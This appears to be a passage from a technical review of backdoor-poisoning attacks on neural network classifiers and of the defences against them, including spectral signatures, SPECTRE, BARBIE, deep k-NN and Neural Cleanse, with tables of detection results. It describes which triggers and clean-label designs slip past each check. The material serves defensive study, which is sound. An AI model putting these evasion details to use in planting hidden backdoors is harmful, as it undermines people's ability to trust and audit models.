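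*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves a general version of the results in the first two rows. When the poison is in a suitable position, filtering doesn't reduce its share of the data at all, either without whitening or after whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate. Whitening with that estimate gives all directions the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction will almost certainly miss the poison.

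SPECTRE ranks the whitened examples by their QUE score, which gives some weight to every direction with excess variation. At one extreme setting, the score uses only the top direction, as in the table.

### Five attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran all four checks on the same poisoned data. (An earlier version was titled *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*.) They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 wrongly labelled images, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class, and trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Each result is an average over three runs.

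The five attacks differ in their triggers. BadNet uses a small patch, as Gu and colleagues did, and Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. ISSBA and Dynamic use a different trigger for each image. TaCT, which Tang and colleagues discovered while developing SCAn, uses a trigger that works only on images from one chosen class. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned images that the check removed, followed by the percentage of clean images it also removed.

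| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.0 / 4.2 | 100 / 7.1 | 99.1 / 3.5 | 100 / 0.2 |
| Blend | 53.8 / 4.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 96.4 / 0.2 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 / 4.3 | 0 / 0 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 100 / 0.2 |
| Dynamic | 87.8 / 4.3 | 30.6 / 5.3 | 62.9 / 0 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| TaCT | 62.9 / 4.3 | 33.1 / 5.4 | 100 / 4.9 | 100 / 0.2 |
| No poison | – / 15.0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 1.5 |

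All four checks do well against BadNet. This fits the view of Abbasi and colleagues that activation filters are effective against many patch attacks with wrong labels. They also say that many classical tools struggle when the trigger changes from image to image, but SPECTRE is an exception, at least on this dataset.

Plots by Qi and colleagues show a visible separation between the poisoned and clean images for every attack, even where the checks failed. They also used the true labels to compute a silhouette score for the two groups in each target class. It was 0.47 for BadNet and 0.26 for Blend, the lowest of the five attacks. Activation clustering and SCAn didn't find the two groups with Blend, partly because there were so few poisoned images. With 300 poisoned images, activation clustering removed 85.3% of the Blend images but also 16.1% of the clean data, while SCAn removed 94.7% of the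 Blend images and no clean data.

Some of the middling figures are probably averages of successful and failed runs. Activation clustering's 33.1% average on TaCT, for example, would result from catching nearly all the TaCT images in one run and none in the other two. If so, a defender who runs the check once can expect to remove either almost all of the poison or none of it, rather than a third.

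SPECTRE loses very little clean data, largely because of its removal rule. Both it and spectral signatures discard 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images, but spectral signatures does this in every class and SPECTRE only in the class with the highest QUE score. With 150 poisoned images, spectral signatures removes 2,250 images and SPECTRE removes 225, so SPECTRE could never lose more than 0.5% of the clean data, even if it chose the wrong class. On unpoisoned data, spectral signatures lost 15.0% of the images and SPECTRE 1.5%, which is consistent with an allowance for 500 poisoned images instead of 150. Losing 15% of the data reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%.

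The comparison favours the checks in two ways. The removal rules for spectral signatures and SPECTRE use the true amount of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. Data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) can also change the results a lot, and Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without it, then reported whichever version gave the better defence.

Against attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to violate latent separability, the four checks removed between 0% and 13.3% of the poisoned images.

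### How a backdoor survives the removal

After each removal, Qi and colleagues trained a new network on the remaining images and measured the attack success rate again. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | No removal | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 58.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 5.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 1.1 | 95.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
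| Dynamic | 97.5 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 46.3 | 7.7 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 96.4 | 65.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the poisoned Dynamic images, leaving about 18 on average, but the attack still worked on 72.4% of triggered images. The method removed a smaller share of the ISSBA images, leaving about 55, yet that backdoor disappeared. With TaCT, about 56 images remained and the attack was as strong as before.

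The new network is trained on the images the check leaves behind, and it learns the backdoor if enough of them are poisoned. How many are enough depends on the trigger, and Blend needs very few. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 Blend images from the start, the attack success rate was 69.7%, compared with 89.0% for 150. A check that removed two thirds of the 150 images at random would therefore leave a backdoor that works most of the time. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, 57 poisoned plane images left among the birds were too few to teach the network the backdoor. SPECTRE did best in Qi and colleagues' comparison because it removed almost all the poisoned images, so differences between triggers had little effect.

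### Traffic signs and larger photographs

SPECTRE's lead does not carry over to GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. There it removed all of the BadNet images but none of the Blend, Dynamic or TaCT images. This is probably because SPECTRE removes images from only one class, a rule that helped it on CIFAR-10. If another class has a higher QUE score than the poisoned one, all of the poison stays in. Spectral signatures, which removes images from every class, removed between 70.9% and 100% of the poison. It also discarded between 17.8% and 25.2% of the clean images, because its removal allowance applies to each of the 43 classes.

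The ranking changed again on ImageNette, which has ten classes of larger photographs. Against two standard attacks, activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison, while SPECTRE removed all of it. SPECTRE also removed 0.1% of the clean data in one case and 9.9% in the other.

*PiDAn* compares some of the same checks on traffic signs and on 20 classes of ImageNet photographs. It separates finding the poisoned class from finding the poisoned images inside it, two tasks that Qi and colleagues' figures combine. For the first task, activation clustering used the silhouette score. At a threshold of 0.10, the lowest that Chen and colleagues had suggested, it flagged around half of the clean classes across the experiments. In the patch attack, it caught 51.0% of the poisoned ImageNet classes and flagged 38.4% of the clean ones, while on traffic signs the rates were 100% and 59.5%. Raising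 the threshold to 0.15 didn't help, because on traffic signs the check then flagged a smaller share of the poisoned classes (3.3%) than of the clean ones (18.8%).

SCAn did much better at finding the class. It flagged every class poisoned with a patch attack and about 5% of the clean classes. But it was poor at picking out the poisoned images within the right class. On ImageNet it flagged 65.8% of the poisoned images and 32.6% of the clean ones in the class. On traffic signs it flagged 35.0% of the poisoned images and 52.1% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Someone could still use such a check to find out whether a supplier's data contains poison, but not to clean the data.

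The paper's own method, also called PiDAn, weights the examples in each class so that the weighted sum of their activation vectors is as long as possible after removing the directions in which the class varies most. Poisoned examples tend to get different weights from clean ones, so the method tests whether the weights form one group or two. In the patch attack, it caught all the poisoned classes at its strictest threshold and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean classes on ImageNet and 4.0% on traffic signs. It identified 96.5% of the poisoned images on ImageNet and 98.5% on traffic signs, but also wrongly flagged 3.0% and 11.9% of the clean images, respectively. It took about two minutes on the ImageNet data, compared with 11.2 hours for SCAn.

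SCAn looks better in the *PiDAn* experiments, where it caught 96.7% of the TaCT classes, than in those of Qi and colleagues, where it removed none of the TaCT images from the traffic signs. The two studies used different networks and tasks. They also used different amounts of poison, with 800 images in one and about 120 in the other.

### From training images to finished models

All four checks need the training data. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect latent separability without it, using the finished model and some clean reference models.

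BARBIE cuts the network at a middle layer and works with the activations there. Take one activation vector v_b that the rest of the network labels as class b, and another, v_k, that it labels as class k. The relative competition score is the smallest share β for which the mixture

(1 − β) v_b + β v_k

gets the label k. If the score is 0.65, the mixture has to be 65% v_k before the label changes, so v_b dominates. In a preliminary test with real images, the average scores of a clean model were near 0.5. With a patch trigger, activations of the target class dominated the others, and their average rose to 0.65. Other kinds of backdoor produced unusually low averages, down to 0.17, so BARBIE looks for deviations in both directions.

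Since the defender has no images, BARBIE constructs the activations by gradient search. For each class, it finds one vector that produces the class's label as strongly as possible, and another that produces the label while suppressing all others. It then computes scores for every pair of classes, plus averages, differences and statistics such as the range and skewness. Ten classes yield 127 indicators. The clean reference models provide a normal range for each indicator.

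With so many indicators, BARBIE can easily flag a clean model by mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 clean models for each dataset and used 60 of them to set the ranges. A new clean model has about a 3% chance (2 in 61) of falling outside the range of those 60 on any one indicator, and it has 127 chances to do so. With these ranges, BARBIE flagged between 16.00% and 22.14% of clean models. Zhang and colleagues therefore widened the ranges, which lowered the false-alarm rate to between 0.29% and 3.65% on the four main datasets. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, it was 5.28% and 5.47%. The detection rate for models with ordinary patch, blended, filter or composite triggers was at least 91.43% on the main datasets, and at least 83.95% when the trigger worked on only one source class.

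Two retests of BARBIE from 2026 found more false alarms than Zhang and colleagues had originally reported. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on a clean-label attack, used the official BARBIE code on 200 clean CIFAR-10 models and reported a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, twice the original figure. BARBIE caught only 2% of the models with that paper's own backdoor. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reported a false-alarm rate of 59.05% on 210 clean models and a detection rate of 87.85%. On traffic signs alone, the false-alarm rate was 61.54%, compared with 0.29% in Zhang and colleagues' results.

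Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean models were more diverse because they were trained from scratch with different random seeds. Yu and colleagues used twelve network architectures in all, while Zhang and colleagues used one per dataset in their main tests. The number of reference models may also matter. The retest had 160 for 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, or about nine each. With nine reference models, a new clean model has a 20% chance of falling outside the unwidened range on a given indicator. Zhang and colleagues found that false alarms fell sharply as they added reference models.

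Yu and colleagues propose a different detector, DFBScanner, which reads the weights of the last layer and computes no activations. The reasoning still starts from activations. If a trigger shifts the last-layer activations from a to a + δ, the target class t beats another class j only when

(w_t − w_j) · a + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

On a clean image of class j the first term is negative, so the other two must outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making w_t longer, turning it towards δ or raising b_t, and each change shows up in the weights of the target class. DFBScanner combines up to 62 measures of these changes and compares the resulting pattern with the average for clean models. This takes about a millisecond per model, while BARBIE took an average of 1.7 hours in the same tests.

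A class's own features can also interfere with detection. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) extends existing detectors so that they search only in directions unrelated to the suspected target class's normal features. This requires a small set of clean examples, so it is less convenient than checking a model without data.

The table gives the false-alarm rates on clean models. Some of the six older detectors search for a trigger, and one reads the last layer, as DFBScanner does.

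| Detector | Source of the result | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BARBIE, 10 to 43 classes | Zhang and colleagues | 0.29% to 3.65% |
| BARBIE, 100 and 200 classes | Zhang and colleagues | 5.28% and 5.47% |
| BARBIE, CIFAR-10 | *Checkerboard* | 7.3% |
| BARBIE, four datasets | Yu and colleagues | 59.05% |
| Six older detectors, four datasets | Yu and colleagues | 10.48% to 21.43% |
| DFBScanner, 210 models | Yu and colleagues | 0.95% |
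| DFBScanner, 382 models | Yu and colleagues | 4.19% |

DFBScanner's lower figure is 2 models out of 210, and the larger test's 16 out of 382 is probably a better guide. Yu and colleagues also tuned the detector for each combination of dataset and architecture, using both backdoored and clean models. DFBScanner's detection rate was 97.22% in the larger test, but fell to between 2.5% and 65% against attacks they designed to evade it.

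Even DFBScanner's false-alarm rate of 4.19% is high for scanning a public repository. If 10 of 1,000 models there are poisoned, DFBScanner would flag about 41 clean models along with nearly all the poisoned ones. BARBIE, at the false-alarm rate in Yu and colleagues' retest, would flag 585 clean models.

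## Clean-label attacks

Most attacks in the earlier comparisons mislabel the poisoned images, and much of the reasoning behind the activation checks relies on that. For example, a "speed limit" class that contains mislabeled stop signs holds two different kinds of image. In a clean-label attack, the labels look correct, so the "speed limit" class would contain no stop signs to find.

Clean-label and feature-collision attacks can be quite different problems for a detector, although Abbasi and colleagues put them under one heading. A label-consistent backdoor has a trigger, such as the yellow sticker, and works on many images that contain it. Feature-collision poisoning makes the model misread a single image that the attacker chose in advance, without using a trigger.

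### Backdoors with plausible labels

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first showed how easily wrong labels can reveal an attack. They added 100 mislabelled images with a trigger to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. Then they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to measure how badly each image in the poisoned set fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

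Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class avoids this problem but hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of a class's images, the attack success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognize an ordinary speed-limit sign by its digits, so training does little to make it associate the sticker with that class. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the poisoned images slightly to make them harder for a network to classify, while keeping them recognizable enough that a person would still agree with the label.

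The network then relied on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that its error on the poisoned images was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower, but its error on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. When they poisoned every image in a class, the trained network misclassified the whole class without the trigger.

Chen and colleagues argued that poisoned activations should separate from clean ones because poisoned examples keep some features of their original class. This argument depends on wrong labels, so it doesn't apply to label-consistent attacks, where the original class is the target class. Tran and colleagues argued that the activations should separate because training amplifies the trigger. That should still happen in label-consistent attacks, since the network depends heavily on the trigger.

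A rough calculation shows what is left of the gap. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector s to the last-layer activations of any image, and let μ_stop and μ_speed be the average activations of clean stop signs and clean speed-limit signs. In a dirty-label attack, the distance between the poisoned stop signs and the clean speed-limit signs is

‖(μ_stop − μ_speed) + s‖

In a label-consistent attack, the poisoned images are speed-limit signs themselves, and the distance is about ‖s‖ if we ignore the other alterations to the images. But s can't be very small if the backdoor works, because it has to move a stop sign's activations across the boundary to "speed limit" when somebody later puts the sticker on the sign. The same s pushes the poisoned training images away from the rest of their class. Activations in real networks don't add this neatly, but the argument suggests that an effective trigger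 will usually leave some trace whatever the labels are.

Correct labels make it harder to decide whether a cluster is poison than to find the cluster. Chen and colleagues recommend a test called exclusionary reclassification, which trains a new network without the cluster and then uses it to classify the cluster's images. The new network would classify most ordinary speed-limit signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, so they would pass the test. The outcome is harder to predict for images like those of Turner and colleagues, because the new network might misclassify them.

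An older method called cluster impurity has the same weakness. It blurs the images in a cluster, which should remove a small trigger, and checks whether the predicted labels change. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) tested it on handwritten digits with a small patch as the trigger. Its AUROC for individual images was 0.964 when the poisoned digits had wrong labels, but 0.488, no better than chance, when they had correct ones. If blurring removes the patch from a 7 labelled as 7, the model should still predict 7, so there is no label change to detect.

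### Poison aimed at one image

In feature-collision poisoning, the attacker picks one image for the model to misclassify, such as a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants labeled "frog". The attacker then adds images to the training set that look like frogs and are labeled "frog", but whose activations in an existing network are close to those of the airplane. Training adjusts the model to classify these images as frogs, which may also put the unaltered airplane photograph on the frog side of the decision boundary.

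Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that the attack's effect on the network depends on how the victim trains it. In transfer learning, a common method that needs little compute, the victim takes a finished network, freezes its hidden layers and retrains only the last layer. One poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed against a network trained this way. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials on a classifier for dogs and fish, each with a different target image, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%. Because the hidden layers were frozen, only the decision boundary in the space of last-layer activations could change, and it rotated by 23 degrees on average.

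Retraining all the layers of a CIFAR-10 network moved the decision boundary by only fractions of a degree. The hidden layers changed instead. They gave a single poisoned frog activations like those of other frogs again, but the target airplane's activations stayed close to those of other airplanes, so the attack failed. With about 50 poisoned images, retraining often moved the target's activations into the wrong class as well. The attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs.

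Clean-label attacks also weaken the assumption behind activation checks that examine each label separately and expect the poison to form its own group. With frozen layers, the poisoned frogs lie among the airplanes, far from the other frogs, but there may be only one of them. In the dog and fish experiment, each class had 900 clean training images. With one poisoned image added, the sufficient condition of Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 73σ, compared with about 8σ when 10% of a class is poison. If the victim retrains all the layers, the poisoned frogs can move back among the ordinary frogs and may no longer form a separate group.

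### The four checks on a label-consistent backdoor

Qi and colleagues included the attack of Turner and colleagues in their comparison on CIFAR-10, again with 150 poisoned images. With no images removed, the attack success rate was 93.6%.

| Check | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 94.4% | 4.2% | 40.8% |
| Activation clustering | 33.3% | 1.0% | 62.2% |
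| SCAn | 66.7% | 4.0% | 32.9% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

As with the TaCT results, the averages of one third and two thirds suggest that each run caught either all the poison or none of it. Activation clustering would then have succeeded in one run out of three, and SCAn in two. The attack success rates fit this explanation. Two runs at 93.6% and one at about 1% would average 62.7%, close to the 62.2% for activation clustering. One run at 93.6% and two at about 1% would average 31.9%, close to the 32.9% for SCAn. This is an inference, since Qi and colleagues give only the averages.

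Spectral signatures left only about eight poisoned images on average, but the backdoor still worked on 40.8% of triggered images. This rate is surprisingly high, since about 55 leftover ISSBA images were too few for the network to learn that backdoor. The average may again combine very different runs.

Correct labels alone evidently don't hide a backdoor from every activation check. SPECTRE removed all the poison, and the two groups in the target class were fairly distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.40, higher than for TaCT and Blend, which both use wrong labels. Using 300 poisoned images instead of 150 raised the attack success rate before removal to 99.6%, but all four checks then removed every poisoned image. BadNet was the only other attack for which all four did so. Spectral signatures still discarded 8.5% of the clean images, while the other three checks discarded at most 0.3%.

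These figures apply to only one clean-label attack. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that spectral signatures could not separate the poisoned samples of a later clean-label attack from clean ones on any of four datasets.

### Testing what a cluster does

Guo, Tondi and Barni designed a detector, CCA-UD, for both clean-label and corrupted-label attacks. It needs the training data, the trained network and a small set of clean examples from every class. It doesn't assume that a class has one or two groups, or that the poisoned group is the smaller one.

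For each class, CCA-UD reduces the activations to two dimensions and runs DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a fixed distance of it. Points that are not within that distance of any core point are outliers, and CCA-UD immediately treats them as poison.

CCA-UD then averages the full activations in a cluster and subtracts the average for the clean examples of that class. If the cluster is poisoned, the difference should consist mainly of the trigger's features. CCA-UD adds this difference to the activations of clean examples from all the other classes and classifies the results with the last part of the network. It flags the cluster if a large enough share of these examples get the label of the cluster's class.

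For a small example, suppose a network has three activations, for octagons, digits and stickers. Its score for "stop" is the first number, and its score for "speed limit" is the second number plus twice the third. Clean speed-limit signs average (0, 4, 0), and a typical stop sign is at (4, 0, 0). DBSCAN has found two unusual clusters in the speed-limit class, one with stickers and one covered in snow. (After the addition, negative activations become zero.)

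| Cluster | Average activations | Difference from clean average | Stop sign plus difference | Scores: stop, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | (0, 1, 4) | (0, −3, 4) | (4, 0, 4) | 4, 8 |
| Snow | (0, 2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4, 0 |

The stickers' difference makes the model classify the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, so CCA-UD flags that cluster. The snow's difference has no such effect, so the snowy signs stay in the dataset, however small their share of the class. This partly solves the problem of harmless sub-groups, but it doesn't help with very small ones. Ten isolated photographs of a rare sign could not form a dense region, so CCA-UD would discard them as outliers without testing them.

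Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of the labels by using the same small patch on handwritten digits with wrong labels and with correct labels. The table gives the AUROC for individual images in the poisoned class, with the wrong-label result first.

| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 0.757 / 0.528 | 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.999 / 0.972 |
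| 13.4% | 0.958 / 0.610 | 0.997 / 0.988 | 1.000 / 0.987 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 / 0.746 | 0.998 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.991 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 / 0.959 | 0.998 / 0.994 | 1.000 / 0.996 |

Correct labels made the poison harder for all three methods to detect, but much harder only for activation clustering. When clean-label poison made up 13.4% of a class or less, activation clustering found none of it at the threshold Guo and colleagues had set. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they counted only backdoors that worked on more than 90% of triggered images. With correct labels, the attack reached that level for only three to five of the ten digits, depending on the amount of poison, so the clean-label averages come from few training sets.

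Averaged over all amounts of clean-label poison, CCA-UD found 96.6% of the poisoned digits and flagged 5.0% of the clean ones in the same class. Its average AUROC was 0.981, slightly below 0.984 for SCAn and 0.990 for Beatrix, the detector from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. CCA-UD clearly outperformed the other detectors on small greyscale images of clothes, also with correct labels, where it found all the poison and flagged 5.3% of the clean images. For this task, Guo and colleagues used a network layer with 9,216 activations per image. Activation clustering reached an AUROC of 0.900, while Beatrix fell to 0.519, probably because it works badly with so many dimensions. They left out SCAn because it needed more than seven days.

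Guo and colleagues chose the false-alarm rate of about 5% by setting every method's threshold to flag as close as possible to 5% of a set of clean examples. CCA-UD flags a similar share of images when the training data contains no poison. On the 60,000 clothing images, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms, which a defender could not take as evidence of an attack. Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on CIFAR-10 only against attacks that use wrong labels, so its clean-label results come from simple grey images.

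### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Poison from a feature-collision attack can be hard to spot within its own class, but in a clean network's activations it lies unusually close to another class. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to detect such poison in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For every training example, their method finds the k other examples with the closest last-hidden-layer activations. It keeps the example if its label is the most common among these neighbours, or tied for most common, and removes it otherwise. For example, it would remove a poisoned frog image surrounded by airplane images.

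The number k must be large enough that poisoned images don't make up the majority of each other's neighbours. Suppose five poisoned frogs lie close together among the airplanes. With k = 5, each has the other four and only one airplane as neighbours, so the method keeps all five. With k = 11, each has four poisoned frogs and seven airplanes as neighbours, so the method removes all five. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisoned images. The defender doesn't know that number, but a value larger than necessary does little harm up to a point. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Above about four times that size, the method removes so many clean images that accuracy falls sharply.

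They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, using 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. They also tested it against the convex polytope attack, a later variant that surrounds the chosen image with several poisoned ones, using 102 sets of five. They compared the method with removing the images farthest from their class average and with a one-class support vector machine, which learns an outline around each class and flags anything outside it.

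| Method | Feature-collision poison found | Clean images removed | Convex polytope poison found | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

After removal with deep k-NN, neither attack ever succeeded. The two methods that look at each class separately missed at least half of the feature-collision poison, which fits the idea that the useful evidence lies in the comparison with other classes. (The distance method did find nearly all of the convex polytope poison, which Peri and colleagues themselves found surprising.)

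Most of the images that deep k-NN removes are clean. A loss of 0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means removing about 300 clean images to catch 50 poisoned ones. In the convex polytope tests, the victim retrained the network on only 500 images, and the method removed about 21 clean images to catch five poisoned ones. Losing these clean images hardly affects accuracy, but the removal of an image would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied it.

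The defence can fail when a class is small. If there are few airplane examples, a poisoned frog may not have enough airplanes around it to outvote the other poisoned frogs. In the tests with convex polytope poison, the defence began to fail when the chosen image's class was less than 70% as large as the others. Duplicating the small class's examples until it matched the others in size solved this. A traffic-sign dataset would need the same correction if some signs were much rarer than others.

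The results also depend on computing the activations with a clean network. Peri and colleagues trained theirs on clean images before looking for the poison, which is realistic for a company that adapts a trusted network to new data. A defender with only the suspect dataset would have to train on the poison first. Shafahi and colleagues saw that the hidden layers can then move the poisoned frogs back among the other frogs. Their neighbours would have the same label, so the method would keep them.

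Peri and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well against attacks that don't produce this kind of grouping. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) later tested it on a newer attack and reports that deep k-NN with small values of k removed fewer of that attack's poisoned images than of the convex polytope ones. Peri and colleagues also did not test the method on label-consistent backdoors. An ordinary speed-limit sign with a sticker would probably have other speed-limit signs as its neighbours, so it would stay in the dataset. The altered images of Turner and colleagues might be removed, because they are hard for a clean network to classify.

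The experiments with deep k-NN and CCA-UD all used images. Both methods compare examples by class label, and much of the text used to train language models is unlabeled.

### Boundary checks

Checks on the decision boundary examine the finished model without using its training labels, so in principle it should matter little whether those labels were correct. A working label-consistent backdoor should bring the "speed limit" region close to the stop signs, just as a dirty-label one does.

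*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that maps the predicted labels on planes through clean images. Its main experiments use seven attacks, none of which it describes as clean-label. It cites SIG, an attack that leaves the labels alone and uses a pattern of stripes as its trigger, but SIG isn't among the seven. For comparison, it also runs Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest trigger that would work for each class, on the same seven attacks. Qi and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on BadNet, Blend and their own attacks, but not on the label-consistent attack.

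BARBIE's detection rate on the clean-label backdoor from *Checkerboard* was only 2%, but this may be due more to the trigger's design than to the labels.

Feature collision should be much harder for a boundary check to detect than a label-consistent backdoor. The attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, so there need not be a small change that sends many images into the same class for a trigger search to find. In the transfer-learning experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees, but a defender could measure this only by comparing the model with an unpoisoned version. When they retrained all the layers, the boundary barely rotated.

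## Neural Cleanse: measuring the distance to the decision boundary

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) checks finished models for backdoors, based on the idea that a backdoor's target class should lie unusually close to every other class. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that sends images of all the other classes into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Later papers call this kind of search trigger inversion, because it works back from the model's behaviour to an input change that would act as a trigger. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images.

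### A short way into one class

Suppose a classifier sorts road signs by a single number. Speed-limit signs lie between 0 and 2, warning signs between 4 and 6, and stop signs between 8 and 10, with boundaries at 3 and 7. To turn every sign into a speed-limit sign, the farthest stop sign has to move from 10 to 3, a distance of 7. Turning every sign into a stop sign also requires a move of 7, from 0 to 7. Warning signs are in the middle, so no sign has to move more than 3 to join them.

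A backdoor adds a second direction, such as the amount of yellow in one corner. Ordinary signs have a value of 0 on it, and the backdoored classifier labels anything above 1 as a speed limit. Every stop sign and warning sign is now just over 1 away from "speed limit", wherever it lies on the original line. The distance to "speed limit" therefore falls from 7 to about 1, while the other two distances stay at 3 and 7.

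Wang and colleagues write the general claim as

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i

where δ(all→t) is the smallest change that sends every input to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the real trigger. The first part is true by definition if the trigger works on every input, because the trigger is itself such a change. The second part is an assumption about attackers and models, namely that triggers are small and clean classes are hard to reach. Several of the method's failures come from there.

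The change also has to work on all the images at once. A tiny change tailored to one image can often alter its label even in a clean model, so the distance from a single image to the boundary wouldn't help much in detecting a poisoned model.

### The search and the anomaly index

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern replaces the image there. Applied to an image x, they produce

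x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

pixel by pixel. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.2, a pattern value of 1 and a mask value of 0.5 ends up at 0.6. A real sticker has mask values of only 0 and 1, but the values in between allow gradient descent to adjust the mask gradually.

For each class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is the classifier's error if t were the right answer, so it is small when the change sends images into t. The second is a penalty on the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. A solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. Without the penalty, the search could simply paint a complete speed-limit sign over every image. The algorithm adjusts the weight λ as it goes, so that the change still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

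The search returns one mask size per class. Suppose a model with ten classes gives these invented sizes:

62, 55, 71, 48, 66, 58, 20, 75, 52, 60

The median is 59. The distances from the median are 3, 4, 12, 11, 7, 1, 39, 16, 7 and 1, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 7. The anomaly index of a class with mask size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Here the denominator is 10.38, so the class with the mask of 20 has an index of 39 / 10.38 = 3.76. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags the class with the mask of 20. The class with the mask of 48 has an index of 1.06, so Neural Cleanse does not flag it.

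A threshold of 2 can flag many clean models because the check tests every class. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged. A clean model with 10 classes would then have roughly a 21% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 43 classes a 63% chance. These figures are only a rough guide, since real mask sizes can't go below zero and may not follow a normal distribution.

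### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. They made four with Gu and colleagues' method, using a trigger that was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. These four models recognized handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two, also for faces, came from earlier work on Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. All six backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered images.

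Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every matching clean model had one below 2. The result was the same when the search used half of the test images instead of the training data. But there were only five different clean models, since the two Trojan Attack models started from the same original. A check that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still pass all five about one time in twenty.

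The method also identified the right target class in all six backdoored models. It wrongly flagged one other class in the model with the square trigger and 23 in the YouTube Face model. Those 23 are 1.8% of that model's clean classes, close to the 2.3% expected from a normal distribution.

The next table compares the real triggers with the recovered ones. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger, and divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set.

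| Model | Classes | Real trigger size | Recovered mask size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

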